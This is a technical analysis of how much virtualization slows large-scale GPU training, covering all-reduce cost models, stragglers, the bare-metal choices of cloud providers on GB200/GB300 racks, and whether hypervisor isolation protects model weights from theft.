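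Ideal throughput in a scaling test is normally a small run's throughput per GPU multiplied by the number of GPUs in the large run. On Vela the small runs were also in virtual machines, so any loss that affects small and large runs equally cancels out, as in this example with invented numbers.

| | Speed per GPU, small run | Speed per GPU, 1,536 GPUs | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | 100 | 80 | 80% |
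| Virtual machines, 10 percent slower | 90 | 72 | 80% |

Both clusters reach 80 percent of their ideal, although one is always 10 percent slower. The figure can also overstate the hypervisor's effect, since it would still be 80 percent if the hypervisor caused no slowdown and the cables and switches caused the whole drop. Only a bare-metal run on the same 1,536 GPUs could separate the hypervisor's effect from that of the cables and switches, and IBM published none.

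Vela loses some performance to network congestion, which would also happen on bare metal. In Vela's second phase, IBM raised the maximum number of servers per rack from three to six without adding network capacity. This left the spine switches, which carry traffic between racks, overcommitted by 50 percent, so servers run short of bandwidth when many of them communicate across racks at once. An all-reduce on 1,024 GPUs peaked at about 70 percent of the hardware's theoretical maximum throughput. The shortfall would include any loss from the hypervisor, but the comparison doesn't separate that loss from congestion.

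Mohan and colleagues also report that the large job used about 45 percent of the GPUs' theoretical computing power for the model's calculations. This figure isn't measured relative to a smaller run, so a loss from virtualization that is the same at every job size would lower it. But it also depends on the model, the software and how the job is split across GPUs. A bare-metal run of Granite-50B with the same settings would help show how much virtualization lowers it.

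Vela's 80 percent isn't unusual. Cisco reports 76 to 80 percent each time it doubled the number of GPUs in its 2026 language-model tests. CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and in 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many GPUs made the job 2.7 times as fast, which is 69 percent of ideal, though CoreWeave calls the scaling "near-linear". IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports scaling of about 90 percent for Llama 3.1 405B in an earlier round of the benchmark.

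These percentages can't be ranked, because the tests set the amount of work differently. CoreWeave divided a fixed job among more GPUs, so each GPU had less computation to hide communication behind. In Azure's 2026 scaling test, each GPU kept the same amount of work as the cluster grew. Increasing the cluster from 7,168 to 8,192 GPUs changed the step time by only 2 milliseconds, and Azure reports an efficiency of 99.8 percent. Azure's test was much easier and increased the cluster by only a seventh, so the result doesn't show that its network is better than CoreWeave's.

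Scaling figures can also include software improvements. Salvator reports 93 percent efficiency for GPT-3 between a run on 3,584 GPUs in the June 2023 round and a run on 10,752 GPUs five months later. NVIDIA had made its software faster between the two rounds. Its run on 4,096 GPUs in the later round was nearly 28 percent faster than the earlier run with only 14 percent more GPUs, an improvement of about 12 percent per GPU. Without that improvement, the efficiency would have been roughly 83 percent, close to Vela's figure, even though the larger run had no hypervisor.

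### Could Linpack offer another comparison?

High-Performance Linpack measures how fast a supercomputer solves a very large system of linear equations. Operators can divide the measured speed by the hardware's theoretical peak to get an efficiency, which avoids using another virtual machine as the baseline. Microsoft's Eagle and NVIDIA's Eos are both H100 supercomputers, so comparing their Linpack efficiencies may provide a second test of Azure's virtual machines.

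Such a comparison would share the main weakness of the GPT-3 result, because Eagle and Eos are different machines. Linpack efficiency depends on the size of the cluster, the size of the equation system, the GPUs' power limits and the clock speed used to calculate the theoretical peak. Any of these could cause a difference of a few percentage points.

Linpack is also a poor substitute for training. On Vela, Linpack's performance per GPU fell to about 80 percent of a single virtual machine's at 512 GPUs, and to about 70 percent at roughly 1,500, where Granite-50B training reached around 80 percent of ideal. The same network slowed the two programs by different amounts because they communicate in different patterns and overlap different amounts of that communication with computation. Vela's Linpack figures again use a virtual machine as the baseline, so they don't show how fast the same GPUs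 would have been on bare metal.

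## What does a 2 percent slower job say about collective throughput?

A 2 percent slower job is, on its own, very weak evidence about collective throughput. Azure's virtual machines took about 2 percent longer than NVIDIA's cluster to finish the same training job. If slower communication caused that gap, collective throughput could have been 6 percent lower or 29 percent lower, depending on how much of each training step the GPUs spent waiting for data. The opposite inference is safer, because someone who has measured a loss of collective throughput can estimate how much it will slow a job down.

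### From throughput to step time

Suppose exposed communication takes up a share *f* of each training step. If collective throughput falls by a fraction *d*, the same data takes 1/(1 − *d*) times as long to move. The rest of the step stays the same, so the step grows by

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{f}{1-d} - f = f \cdot \frac{d}{1-d}$$

If throughput falls by 9 percent, *d*/(1 − *d*) is about 0.099, so the step takes about 1 percent longer if *f* is 0.1 and about 3 percent longer if *f* is 0.3.

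Solving the formula for *d* gives *d* = *s*/(*f* + *s*), which converts a slowdown *s* into a loss of throughput. The table shows the loss of throughput that would produce a 2 percent slowdown if communication were the only cause.

| Exposed communication, share of step | Loss of collective throughput |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 29% |

A large loss of collective throughput can cause only a small loss of training speed. In Azure's 2026 record run, traffic between racks added only 1.6 percent to each step. If that traffic had slowed the job by 2 percent, its throughput would have fallen by more than half.

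The formula assumes that communication hidden behind computation stays hidden even when it takes longer. Under that assumption, a 10-second step with 1 second of exposed and 3 seconds of hidden communication grows by 1.1 percent if throughput falls by 10 percent. If computation covers none of the extra 0.33 seconds of hidden communication, the step grows by 4.4 percent. Using the exposed share for *f* therefore gives the smallest possible slowdown, and using the share of all communication gives the largest.

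### The cost of a ring all-reduce

The loss *d* also varies with the size of the message, because an all-reduce takes two kinds of time. Each of the ring's 2(*n* − 1) steps has a fixed delay α, however little data it carries. The rest is the time needed to send the data itself, which depends on the data size *S* and the bandwidth *B*. The total time is

$$T = 2(n-1)\,\alpha + \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\cdot\frac{S}{B}$$

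An all-reduce of 1 GB across 1,024 GPUs takes 50.2 milliseconds at 50 GB/s (the speed of one 400 Gb/s network card) with a delay of 5 microseconds per step. The transfer takes 40 milliseconds, and the 2,046 steps add 10.2 milliseconds of latency. Five microseconds is realistic, since *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives about 6 microseconds per step for the protocol NCCL uses for large messages.

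The second row of the table assumes 9 percent less bandwidth and 7 percent more latency, the losses Alibaba measured on a shared network card. The third row is an invented case in which the virtual machine keeps its full bandwidth but adds 1 microsecond to every step.

| | 1 GB | 1 MB |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 50.2 ms | 10.3 ms |
| 9% less bandwidth, 7% more latency | 54.9 ms (9% longer) | 11.0 ms (7% longer) |
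| 1 microsecond more per step | 52.2 ms (4% longer) | 12.3 ms (20% longer) |

At 1 MB, the transfer itself takes only 0.04 milliseconds and nearly all the time is latency, so a loss of bandwidth hardly matters. The example probably overstates the effect of the extra latency, because with eight GPUs per server, only about one step in eight sends data across the network, and the others use NVLink. Alibaba also measured its 7 percent on simple 8-byte transfers, whereas part of the 5 microseconds is NCCL's own synchronization. But the example may understate the bandwidth. NCCL can send data through several network cards at once, and with eight cards the 1 GB transfer would take 5 milliseconds instead of 40, so latency would matter more even for large messages.

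NCCL would not normally use a ring for 1 MB on this many GPUs. It chooses an algorithm and a protocol by estimating how long the operation will take, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding NCCL Tuning to Accelerate GPU to GPU Communication*. For small messages, a tree is usually faster. Each GPU in the tree adds its own data to what it receives from below and passes the sum up. The GPU at the top then sends the total back down.

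As Hu and colleagues explain, NCCL's tree branches only between servers, and a chain links the GPUs within each server. With 128 servers of eight GPUs, data takes about 14 steps up the tree and 14 down. At 5 microseconds per step, that is 0.14 milliseconds of latency, compared with 10.2 for the ring. In their tests on 16 servers, the ring was faster for large messages and the tree for small ones.

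NCCL also has a low-latency protocol for small messages, which cuts the delay to about 1 microsecond per step. This protocol can't use GPUDirect RDMA because it keeps the data in main memory, where the processor can quickly check whether the data is ready to send. Small messages therefore depend more on the virtual machine's main memory and processors, which a 1 GB benchmark barely tests. A virtual machine that matches bare metal at 1 GB could still be slower at 64 KB, for reasons unrelated to the direct path between GPU and network card.

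The ring formula is only an approximation. Hu and colleagues decided against using a formula of this type for NCCL because too many other things affect the time, such as whether four GPUs are in one server or in four. *FSMoE* (2025), a paper on a training system for mixture-of-experts models, treats the time for each collective operation as a start-up time plus a time per byte. An engineer could fit those two values on one cluster, with and without a hypervisor, and compare the results.

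On IBM's Vela cluster, the throughput of a 64 MB all-reduce fell by about 78 percent between 16 and 1,752 GPUs. The formula predicts a drop of 77 to 87 percent, assuming 5 microseconds per step and a bandwidth of 25 to 50 GB/s. Congestion probably contributed to the real drop, so the close match may be partly luck.

### How much communication is exposed?

Lu and colleagues report the ratio of communication to computation for four training jobs. A job with a ratio of 32.5 percent spends 32.5 seconds communicating for every 100 seconds computing. If communication and computation don't overlap, communication takes up 32.5/132.5 of the step, or about 25 percent.

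The table shows all four ratios converted this way. The last column leaves out the traffic from splitting individual layers across GPUs. These jobs split layers across at most four GPUs, so this traffic can stay inside a server.

| Job | GPUs | Communication relative to computation | Share of step without overlap | Share without traffic from split layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 33B | 888 | 28.2% | 22% | 18% |
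| GPT 200B | 1,632 | 32.5% | 25% | 16% |
| Llama 2B | 16 | 17.3% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 13B | 440 | 10.5% | 10% | 10% |

The heading in the original table is only "communication ratio", so the figures could be shares of step time after all. In that case, the four jobs would spend 10 to 32 percent of each step communicating.

Both readings give upper limits for *f*, because the jobs can hide some of this communication, though Lu and colleagues write that most jobs can't hide all of it. With the shares in the last column, a 9 percent loss of network throughput would slow these jobs by at most 1 to 2 percent. A 2 percent slowdown from network traffic would require a throughput loss of at least 10 to 17 percent.

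The exposed share also depends on the batch size, which explains the results of IBM's T5 11B test. Each GPU stored only part of the model and collected the rest of each layer from the other GPUs as needed. The amount of data to collect doesn't depend on the batch size, but the computation grows with every example in the batch. At a batch size of 1, there was too little computation to hide most of the communication, but at 32 there was enough, so Mohan and colleagues could train over TCP at about 92 percent of GPUDirect's speed.

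The slowdown formula gives a rough estimate of *f* for the large batch. TCP's peak all-reduce throughput on Vela is about a fifth of GPUDirect's, so *d* is 0.8 and *d*/(1 − *d*) is 4. With TCP, training runs at 92 percent of its GPUDirect speed, so each step takes 8.7 percent longer. Dividing by 4 gives an exposed share of about 2 percent with GPUDirect. The true share may be lower, because TCP probably exposed some communication that was hidden with GPUDirect. IBM measured the fivefold difference on 1,024 GPUs, so it may not be exact for the 256 in this test. Even so, a benchmark with a large batch can show little slowdown on a much slower network.

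Other jobs on the same cluster were more sensitive to collective throughput. Mohan and colleagues report that language models typically trained about twice as fast with GPUDirect as with TCP. By the same calculation, the exposed share of these models' training time could be as high as 25 percent. A 9 percent loss of throughput would then slow training by about 2.5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for T5 at the large batch size.

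### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models usually communicate more per unit of computation than dense models. They contain many small networks called experts, which engineers spread across GPUs, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Moving tokens between GPUs requires an all-to-all, a collective operation where every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Each mixture-of-experts layer needs one all-to-all to send tokens to their experts and another to return the results, and training repeats both when computing gradients.

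These models also have less computation to overlap with the traffic. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. It needs enough GPUs to store all the weights, but each token takes only about as much computation as it would in a model one-eighteenth the size.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MegaScale-MoE* that communication took 32 percent of total training time for one of ByteDance's internal models on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, and 43.6 percent of the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. They expect communication to become a bigger bottleneck as GPUs get faster and training uses less precise numbers, because both reduce computing time.

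If all of that 32 percent were exposed network traffic, a 9 percent loss of collective throughput would make training 3.2 percent slower. The difference between models matters when a lab relies on someone else's benchmark, because the slowdown is proportional to *f*. If Azure's GPT-3 job had an exposed share of 5 percent and ran 2 percent slower because of slower communication, a job with an exposed share of 32 percent and the same loss of collective throughput would take almost 13 percent longer.

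Better software can prevent much of this slowdown. ByteDance's MegaScale-MoE system runs most of the communication during computation and keeps the experts' traffic within each server. That traffic uses NVLink, so a slower network card doesn't affect it. Experts spread across servers have to use links with a fifth to a tenth of NVLink's bandwidth, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. On 1,440 GPUs, MegaScale-MoE trained a model with 352 billion weights 1.88 times as fast as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software, although only part of the gain came from overlapping communication with computation.

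An all-reduce benchmark may also be a poor guide to how virtualization affects an all-to-all. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU exchanges data with only two neighbours, whereas in an all-to-all it does so with every other GPU. Hu and colleagues note that NCCL's basic operations work best with a small, fixed number of senders and receivers, and are less effective for an all-to-all. IBM's controlled comparison of virtual machines and bare metal covered only all-reduce, so the loss for all-to-all traffic between servers remains unknown.

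### Why one slow server delays every GPU

A job can also become 2 percent slower without any loss of collective throughput. If one server reaches an all-reduce 100 milliseconds late, the other GPUs wait for its data, which then moves at normal speed. Engineers call the late server a straggler.

A tool that records only how long each GPU spends in the all-reduce would make waiting for a late GPU look like a slow network. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) separate the two by counting the time before the last GPU joins the operation as waiting and the time after as transfer.

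Researchers studied 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers. In reality, 42.5 percent of the jobs were at least 10 percent slower than in the simulation, and stragglers wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU time. Slow computation caused most of the delay, and communication caused little. ByteDance's cluster has ample network bandwidth, so communication could cause more delay on clusters with less.

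Faulty servers accounted for more than half of the delay in only 1.7 percent of the slowed jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. More often, jobs were slow because engineers had divided the work unevenly between GPUs, or because some batches contained longer texts that needed more computation.

Pauses in Python, the language that controls the training program, are another common cause of delay, and they resemble delays from a hypervisor. Python occasionally pauses a process to free unused memory, which can take hundreds of milliseconds. Each process pauses at a different time, and each pause holds up the whole job. When ByteDance made all processes pause at the same time, one job became 12.6 percent faster. The lost interrupts on Vela caused similar slowdowns.

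Brief server pauses are easy to miss in a small test. Suppose a hypervisor bug pauses each server for 100 milliseconds in one of every 1,000 steps, and a step normally takes 4 seconds. With four servers, as in IBM's comparison, pauses affect only 0.4 percent of steps. With 1,344 servers, as in Azure's GPT-3 run, the chance that at least one server pauses during a step is 1 − 0.999^1344, or 74 percent. The large job would take about 1.8 percent longer, even if its network were as fast as on bare metal.

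Lin and colleagues found no clear link between the size of real jobs at ByteDance and their slowdown, possibly because engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more closely. A comparison of virtual machines with bare metal should therefore record when each GPU enters and leaves every collective operation. Longer transfers would point to the network path, while longer waits would point to delays on individual servers.

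## If virtual machines cost so little, why are some of the newest GPU servers rented as bare metal?

Cloud providers can have good reason to drop the hypervisor even if it barely slows training, because customers who rent whole servers get little use out of it. The move to bare metal is therefore weak evidence that virtual machines greatly reduce throughput. But in one published measurement, training steps of a large mixture-of-experts model took 12 to 14 percent longer on a virtualized rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips than on bare metal, until engineers gave the virtual machines direct access to one more piece of hardware.

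### Who rents what

Google's GPU servers are the best circumstantial evidence that virtualization has a real drawback. Google Cloud rents its GB200 servers, the A4X series, only as virtual machines, but rents the newer GB300 servers, called A4X Max, only as bare metal. Servers in both series have two NVIDIA Grace processors and four GPUs, so Google chose bare metal for A4X Max even though it already had a very similar server working as a virtual machine. The A5X series, which uses NVIDIA's next generation of chips (Vera Rubin), is also bare metal.

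Other companies made the same choice. Lambda, which also rents virtual machines, introduced bare-metal instances with the GB300. Oracle's *GPU Memory Cluster and Memory Fabric* lists only bare-metal servers for the GB200 and GB300. CoreWeave runs its whole cloud without a hypervisor.

Microsoft, by contrast, rents both generations as virtual machines. Signal65's *Breaking the Million Token Barrier* (2025) describes an Azure GB300 rack as 18 virtual machines with four GPUs each, and Microsoft names OpenAI among the users of its GB200 virtual machines. Nebius also uses virtual machines for these racks. AWS says its GB200 racks run on its Nitro System, which it uses for both virtual machines and bare metal, so this doesn't show whether the racks run a hypervisor.

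### The reasons providers give

Google gives no reason for the change. Lohmeyer (2025), in *Expanding our NVIDIA partnership*, announced A4X Max without mentioning that it is bare metal. Google Cloud's *Bare metal instances* recommends such machines for running other companies' hypervisors, reading the processor's performance counters and using software whose licence rules out virtual machines. It also mentions programs sensitive to processor performance, but not communication between GPUs. Google also rents many servers without GPUs as bare metal, some of them for very large databases.

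CoreWeave and Lambda cite performance as a reason to offer bare metal. CoreWeave's *Bare Metal Servers* argues that virtualization "often limits performance", and Lambda promises "uncompromised performance", but neither company supports its claim with a measurement. Lambda says more specifically that some customers, including quantitative traders and leading AI labs, want hardware that behaves predictably. A virtual machine that sometimes pauses could match bare metal's average performance and still be too unpredictable for these customers.

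The same customers want control over the hardware, including its firmware. CoreWeave adds that its customers get more detailed measurements without a hypervisor. But bare metal doesn't guarantee such detail either. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *CoreWeave*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that CoreWeave's security restrictions block many CPU and GPU profiling tools by default.

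Lambda's third reason is attestation, or cryptographic evidence of what firmware and software a server has started. Some customers who run models on sensitive data want to check every layer. Lambda's bare-metal machines give them direct access to the TPM, a security chip that records measurements of the software as the server starts. In a rented virtual machine, they would also have to trust the provider's hypervisor. These customers choose bare metal for security, so their preference is not evidence about speed.

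Engineering effort probably matters too, although providers have little reason to advertise it. At IBM, Mohan and colleagues found that server makers seldom test AI machines with open-source hypervisors. NVIDIA now publishes a guide to getting near bare-metal performance from KVM, but it covers servers with eight H200 GPUs rather than racks. For GB300 racks, NVIDIA's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* points its partner clouds to an open-source project for managing bare-metal servers.

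A small provider that follows NVIDIA's design can therefore save itself a lot of work by leaving out the hypervisor. The racks take a lot of work even without one. Oracle's engineers had to write new management interfaces for them, according to the company's *How OCI bet big on modern AI cloud*. This explains Google's choice less well, since Google has its own hypervisor and the staff to adapt it, though it may still have wanted to ship sooner.

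### What a hypervisor has to handle in a rack

In an ordinary eight-GPU server, one virtual machine can contain all the GPUs that NVLink connects. GB200 and GB300 racks extend NVLink to 72 GPUs in 18 servers. If a rack were virtualized, each server would run its own hypervisor, and GPUs in 18 virtual machines would read and write each other's memory over NVLink. This traffic would bypass the network cards and the IOMMU, and no single hypervisor would control it.

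The provider therefore has to divide the rack in the NVLink network itself. Google does this on its bare-metal machines. According to Google Cloud's *Create an AI-optimized instance with A4X Max*, a customer can use all 72 GPUs as one group or split the rack into independent servers of four GPUs. This doesn't require a hypervisor, and adding one wouldn't remove the need to divide the network.

The processors are also harder to virtualize. Each Grace processor connects to two GPUs over NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe. This link is faster and lets each chip address the other's memory directly. The hypervisor has to expose both kinds of memory to the guest (on A4X, 884 GB attached to the processors and 744 GB on the GPUs). It also has to report which memory is close to which processor and let the GPUs translate addresses with the guest's own tables.

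Renting a virtual machine can mean getting slightly less of the server. Google lists its bare-metal A4X Max with 144 processor cores and 960 GB of processor memory, and its virtual A4X with 140 cores and 884 GB. If the physical servers have the same number of cores and amount of memory, Google keeps about 3 percent of the cores and 8 percent of the memory on the A4X for the host.

### A 12 percent loss on GB200

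The most useful measurement of a virtualized rack comes from a blog post about NVIDIA's Exemplar Cloud programme. To pass, a cloud must reach 95 percent of the training throughput of NVIDIA's reference design. NVIDIA describes a partner whose GB200 virtual machines trained dense models such as Llama 3 70B within 3 percent of the bare-metal reference. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, whose training steps took 12 to 14 percent longer.

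A DeepSeek-V3 step consists of many small GPU operations, and the processor has to prepare each one. Suppose preparing an operation takes 4 microseconds on bare metal and 6 in a virtual machine. If the GPU takes 50 microseconds to run each operation, the processor has the next one ready in time in both cases. If the GPU takes only 5, it waits a microsecond for each operation in the virtual machine.

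NVIDIA's engineers first ruled out a slow processor, because a test of single-thread speed gave nearly the same result on both clusters. They then profiled the host's processors for 30 seconds and found that 24 percent of the cycles went to one function, which sends commands to the SMMU, the Arm version of an IOMMU.

Those commands keep address translations up to date. When software releases a block of memory, the SMMU has to discard its stored translation for that block, or a device could still reach memory that now belongs to something else. An operating system on bare metal sends the command itself. In the partner's virtual machines, each such command took a detour:

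1. The guest tried to send the command, and the processor stopped the guest and switched to the host.
2. The host put the command into a single queue that all the processor cores shared.
3. Other cores with commands of their own had to wait for their turn.

The Grace processor has a feature called VCMDQ that gives a guest its own command queue in hardware, but the partner hadn't turned it on. Turning it on requires a suitable Linux kernel on the host and a recent version of the virtualization software. With VCMDQ, the bottleneck disappeared and DeepSeek-V3's step time came within NVIDIA's tolerance. As with passthrough, the guest runs faster because it uses the hardware directly instead of going through the host.

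NVIDIA doesn't say how large the remaining gap is. A cluster at 95 percent of the reference throughput would take 5.3 percent longer per step, so a cluster "within tolerance" could still be several percent slower than the reference.

The loss on the GB200 rack arose in the processor's memory management, so a virtual machine can lose performance even when the GPUs and InfiniBand cards aren't virtualized. This weakens a common argument for virtual machines. Nebius, for example, says that its virtual machines lose no performance because it doesn't virtualize those devices. An all-reduce benchmark would probably have missed the GB200 loss, because it repeats the same transfer from the same buffers and gives the processor little to do.

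NVIDIA's post covers three other clusters that fell short of the reference:

| Cluster | Gap | Main causes | Due to virtualization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, virtual | 12–14% | SMMU commands went through the host | Yes |
| H100, virtual | 12% | Power settings; host and training programs shared cores | Partly |
| GB300, not described as virtual | 31% | Too few queue pairs per connection | No |
| B200, virtual | 13–53% | NCCL's topology file was missing where training ran | Indirectly |

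On the H100 cluster, a power setting that kept busy cores from reaching full speed accounted for about 4 percent, though a bare-metal server could have the same setting. The hypervisor's background threads caused the rest of the visible slowdown. They ran on the same cores as the programs that load training data, causing pauses of 50 to 100 milliseconds. After several fixes, the gap with bare metal was 3 percent.

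NVIDIA's list of those fixes includes turning off "mitigations", which are probably Linux's defences against processor flaws such as Spectre that can let one program read another's data. A lab that adopts virtual machines for security should leave these defences on, and might then lose more than 3 percent.

In the B200 case, the benchmark was correct for the virtual machine but didn't reflect the training job's performance. NCCL's tests ran at full speed in the virtual machine, where the provider had put a topology file. The training job ran in a container inside that virtual machine, and nobody had made the file available in the container. NCCL inferred the layout instead, without reporting an error, and some collective operations took two to four times as long.

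On GB300 racks with 512 GPUs, raising the number of queue pairs per connection from one to four cut the step time from 1.09 to 0.83 seconds. This is the largest gap that NVIDIA traces to a single network setting, and it had nothing to do with a hypervisor. A provider that moved from virtual machines to bare metal and tuned this setting at the same time could easily mistake the setting's speedup for a benefit of bare metal.

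### Other results from virtualized racks

None of the providers appears to have published a training comparison between virtual and bare-metal GB300 racks. Nebius's 72-GPU MLPerf times were close to those of Lambda's bare-metal rack, but the two companies used separate systems. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reports that its initial tests seem to support Nebius's claim of equal performance.

Gitau and Affaticati (2025) report in *Breaking the Million-Token Barrier* that one rack of Azure's GB300 virtual machines generated 1.1 million tokens per second with Llama 2 70B, 27 percent more than Azure's GB200 record. The test doesn't compare virtual machines with bare metal. The model is also small enough to run separately in each virtual machine, so the test provides little evidence about traffic between them.

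Azure may have better evidence that it hasn't released. In *Azure Recognized as an NVIDIA Cloud Exemplar*, Aznar (2026) writes that NVIDIA recognized Azure as the first cloud with Exemplar performance "aligned with GB300-class" systems. If NVIDIA tested the virtual machines that Azure rents and applied its usual threshold, those machines reached at least 95 percent of the reference performance. But Aznar gives no figures and doesn't specify which machines NVIDIA tested. Oracle's *OCI achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud* reports the same status for bare-metal GB200 servers.

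### How providers isolate customers without a hypervisor

A customer on bare metal controls the server's operating system, so the provider has to enforce its rules somewhere else. Many providers use a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. NVIDIA's version is called BlueField.

On Lambda's machines, the BlueField card gives the server its network identity and manages storage located elsewhere, which appears to the server as a local disk it can start from. Lambda runs the card in a mode that prevents the server from changing the card's software. A second small computer on the motherboard, the baseboard management controller (BMC), lets Lambda monitor the hardware and control how the server starts.

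CoreWeave's design is similar. Nanos and colleagues write that the DPU "becomes the enforced boundary, not the hypervisor". CoreWeave blocks connections from the server to its BMC, because an attacker who took over the BMC would control the machine from below the operating system. Before another customer gets a server, CoreWeave restarts it over the network into a clean state. It separates customers on InfiniBand with partition keys, and it doesn't let its highest-security customers share a network that has SHARP turned on.

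In this design, the DPU has controlled only the ordinary network, which connects the servers to users and storage. The GPUs exchange training data through separate network cards. Software on the server traditionally configures those cards, and on bare metal the customer controls that software. With Vera Rubin, NVIDIA is introducing BlueField Astra, which connects the DPU directly to the GPUs' network cards so that the server's software no longer configures them. NVIDIA says this is the first time that the DPU controls all of a server's network traffic.

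On GB300 racks, a provider needs another way to enforce separation on the training network, such as rules in the switches. Lambda avoids much of the problem by initially offering its bare-metal machines on physically isolated, single-customer clusters.

Moving control to a DPU protects the provider and its other customers, but it leaves no barrier inside the server between the customer's operating system and the hardware. If an attacker breaks out of a training program and takes over that operating system, no hypervisor limits which devices, memory or firmware they can reach. The DPU can still restrict where the server sends data over the networks that the DPU controls.

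Providers also lose some conveniences with bare metal. Virtual machines start faster, and their disks are easier to copy, resize and restore, which is why Nebius and Crusoe keep them even though neither company divides GPU servers between customers. Google can't measure processor use on its bare-metal machines from outside the operating system, or move a running machine to another server. Most of these machines also lack a virtual TPM, although A4X Max and A5X have one.

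### What the choice of bare metal can prove

Several of a hypervisor's usual benefits don't apply to large training clusters. Nanos and colleagues point out that nearly all of CoreWeave's customers use whole servers, so CoreWeave has no need to divide them. Google didn't lose live migration when it switched from A4X virtual machines to bare-metal A4X Max, because it stops and restarts both for maintenance.

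If a hypervisor does so little for these customers, even a tiny loss of performance is a reason to remove it. At $3 per GPU-hour, 1 percent of a 10,000-GPU cluster is worth about $2.6 million a year. A provider would therefore have a motive to choose bare metal whether virtualization reduced performance by 1 percent or 10, so the choice alone doesn't show how large the loss is.

Google's switch is somewhat stronger evidence than CoreWeave's long-standing policy, because Google had already run virtual machines on Grace processors and knew their overhead. Its engineers may have run into the same SMMU problem as NVIDIA's partner, which would fit the timing. But Google has published nothing that confirms this, and it still rents A4X only as virtual machines.

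Microsoft's and Nebius's choices suggest the opposite. Customers who rent thousands of GPUs can test a cluster before they commit, and they would probably notice a 12 percent performance loss on popular models. The two companies probably wouldn't both accept a loss that large on their most expensive machines if they couldn't fix it. A loss of 2 or 3 percent is more plausible, since a provider could make up for it with a slightly lower price.

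## Is the isolation that was measured the isolation that protecting weights needs?

The measured isolation is mostly not the kind that protecting weights needs. The cloud benchmarks measure the overhead of separating a virtual machine from its host and from other customers. In an ordinary training setup, this boundary doesn't separate the weights from the software that an attacker is most likely to break into, because both are inside the virtual machine. If a lab drew the boundary somewhere else, the published figures would still be a fair guide to the overhead, as long as little data crossed the new boundary and none of it belonged to an all-reduce.

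### What a rented virtual machine separates

A cloud provider uses the hypervisor to protect itself from its customers and its customers from each other. An attacker who takes over one guest shouldn't be able to change the host's software or read another customer's memory.

The hypervisor does not protect the weights from software running inside the guest. On IBM's Vela, one guest has all eight of a server's GPUs and runs the training program, its libraries and the GPU drivers. The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory. An attacker could get in through a flaw in a library that loads training data, then gain administrator rights in the guest. They could then copy the weights from the GPUs, or wait for the training program to save them to disk, without breaking the hypervisor's isolation.

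An attacker in a single guest may be able to record the whole model. If a job splits every layer's weights across the cluster and gathers them as needed, the entire model passes through every server at every step, even in a cluster of a thousand servers.

Encrypting the guest's memory against the host doesn't close this gap. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers virtual machines with such encryption and lists vulnerable inference code inside them among the threats that remain.

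### Three places to draw the boundary

The table compares the usual cloud arrangement with two that would protect weights better. Orchestration means the software that decides where each job runs, starts it, restarts it after failures and collects its logs.

| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | How often | Do the cloud benchmarks measure the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one guest per server | Setup requests to the host | Mostly at start-up | Yes |
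| Orchestration in one guest, GPUs and weights in another | Commands and status reports | From once per job to thousands of times per step | No |
| Guests cut off from outside networks | Data and approved code going in, results coming out | Steadily, at a low rate | Only for traffic between the training servers |

If everything runs in one guest, the results from IBM, Alibaba and Azure apply directly. This arrangement has some security value even though the weights are exposed. An attacker in the guest can't easily hide in the host's software, and the host can still filter the guest's ordinary network traffic. On Vela, for example, the host's networking software includes a firewall. The host can also install rules in the network card that restrict where training traffic goes, but it can't inspect that traffic, which bypasses its software.

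### Orchestration in a guest of its own

Orchestration software is a likely way in for an attacker because it receives requests from many users and other systems. It doesn't need to read the weights to do its job. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar separation in a service for running trained models, where the model server runs inside a protected virtual machine and the orchestration layer runs outside it. Cohere designed this to keep customers' prompts private, so it isn't evidence about the cost of isolation in training.

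The cost depends on how closely the orchestration guest controls the work. In this example, a training step takes 2 seconds, each message across the boundary takes 100 microseconds, and the GPUs wait for every message. The example also uses Bonato and colleagues' count of about 200 communication operations per step for Llama 8B. The other figures are invented.

| What needs a message across the boundary | Messages per step | Time added to the step |
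|---|---|---|
| One status report | 1 | 0.005% |
| Every collective operation | 200 | 1% |
| Every GPU operation | 50,000 | 250% |

A real system could send many commands ahead of time, so the GPUs would rarely have to wait. But the example shows why the cloud benchmarks can't provide a single figure for how much this arrangement slows training. If only status reports and job commands cross the boundary, the slowdown should be close to zero. Lu and colleagues accepted a slightly slower route for Stellar's control messages for the same reason. Even the slow virtual network in Osaka carried 1.6 GB/s in a single stream, far more than such messages need.

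The separation protects the weights only if the commands the orchestration guest can send to the other guest are also narrow. If it can make the other guest run any program, an attacker can send one that copies the weights. Even a harmless-looking option, such as where to save the model, could be used to send a copy to the attacker's storage.

Thiergart and colleagues address this problem in their draft standard for the fifth security level. They require the GPUs to run only signed code and also want protection against an attacker who combines several approved operations to leak data. For this protection, they suggest that the GPU's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or that the lab could merge operations into larger units and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination.

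The draft also puts a boundary between the GPU and the rest of the server. The GPU would block the host from reading sensitive memory, even if an attacker fully controlled the host. The server's main processor would still have to send the GPU its instructions, possibly in thousands of messages per step. Small delays matter at that rate, as DeepSeek-V3's slowdown on GB200 virtual machines showed.

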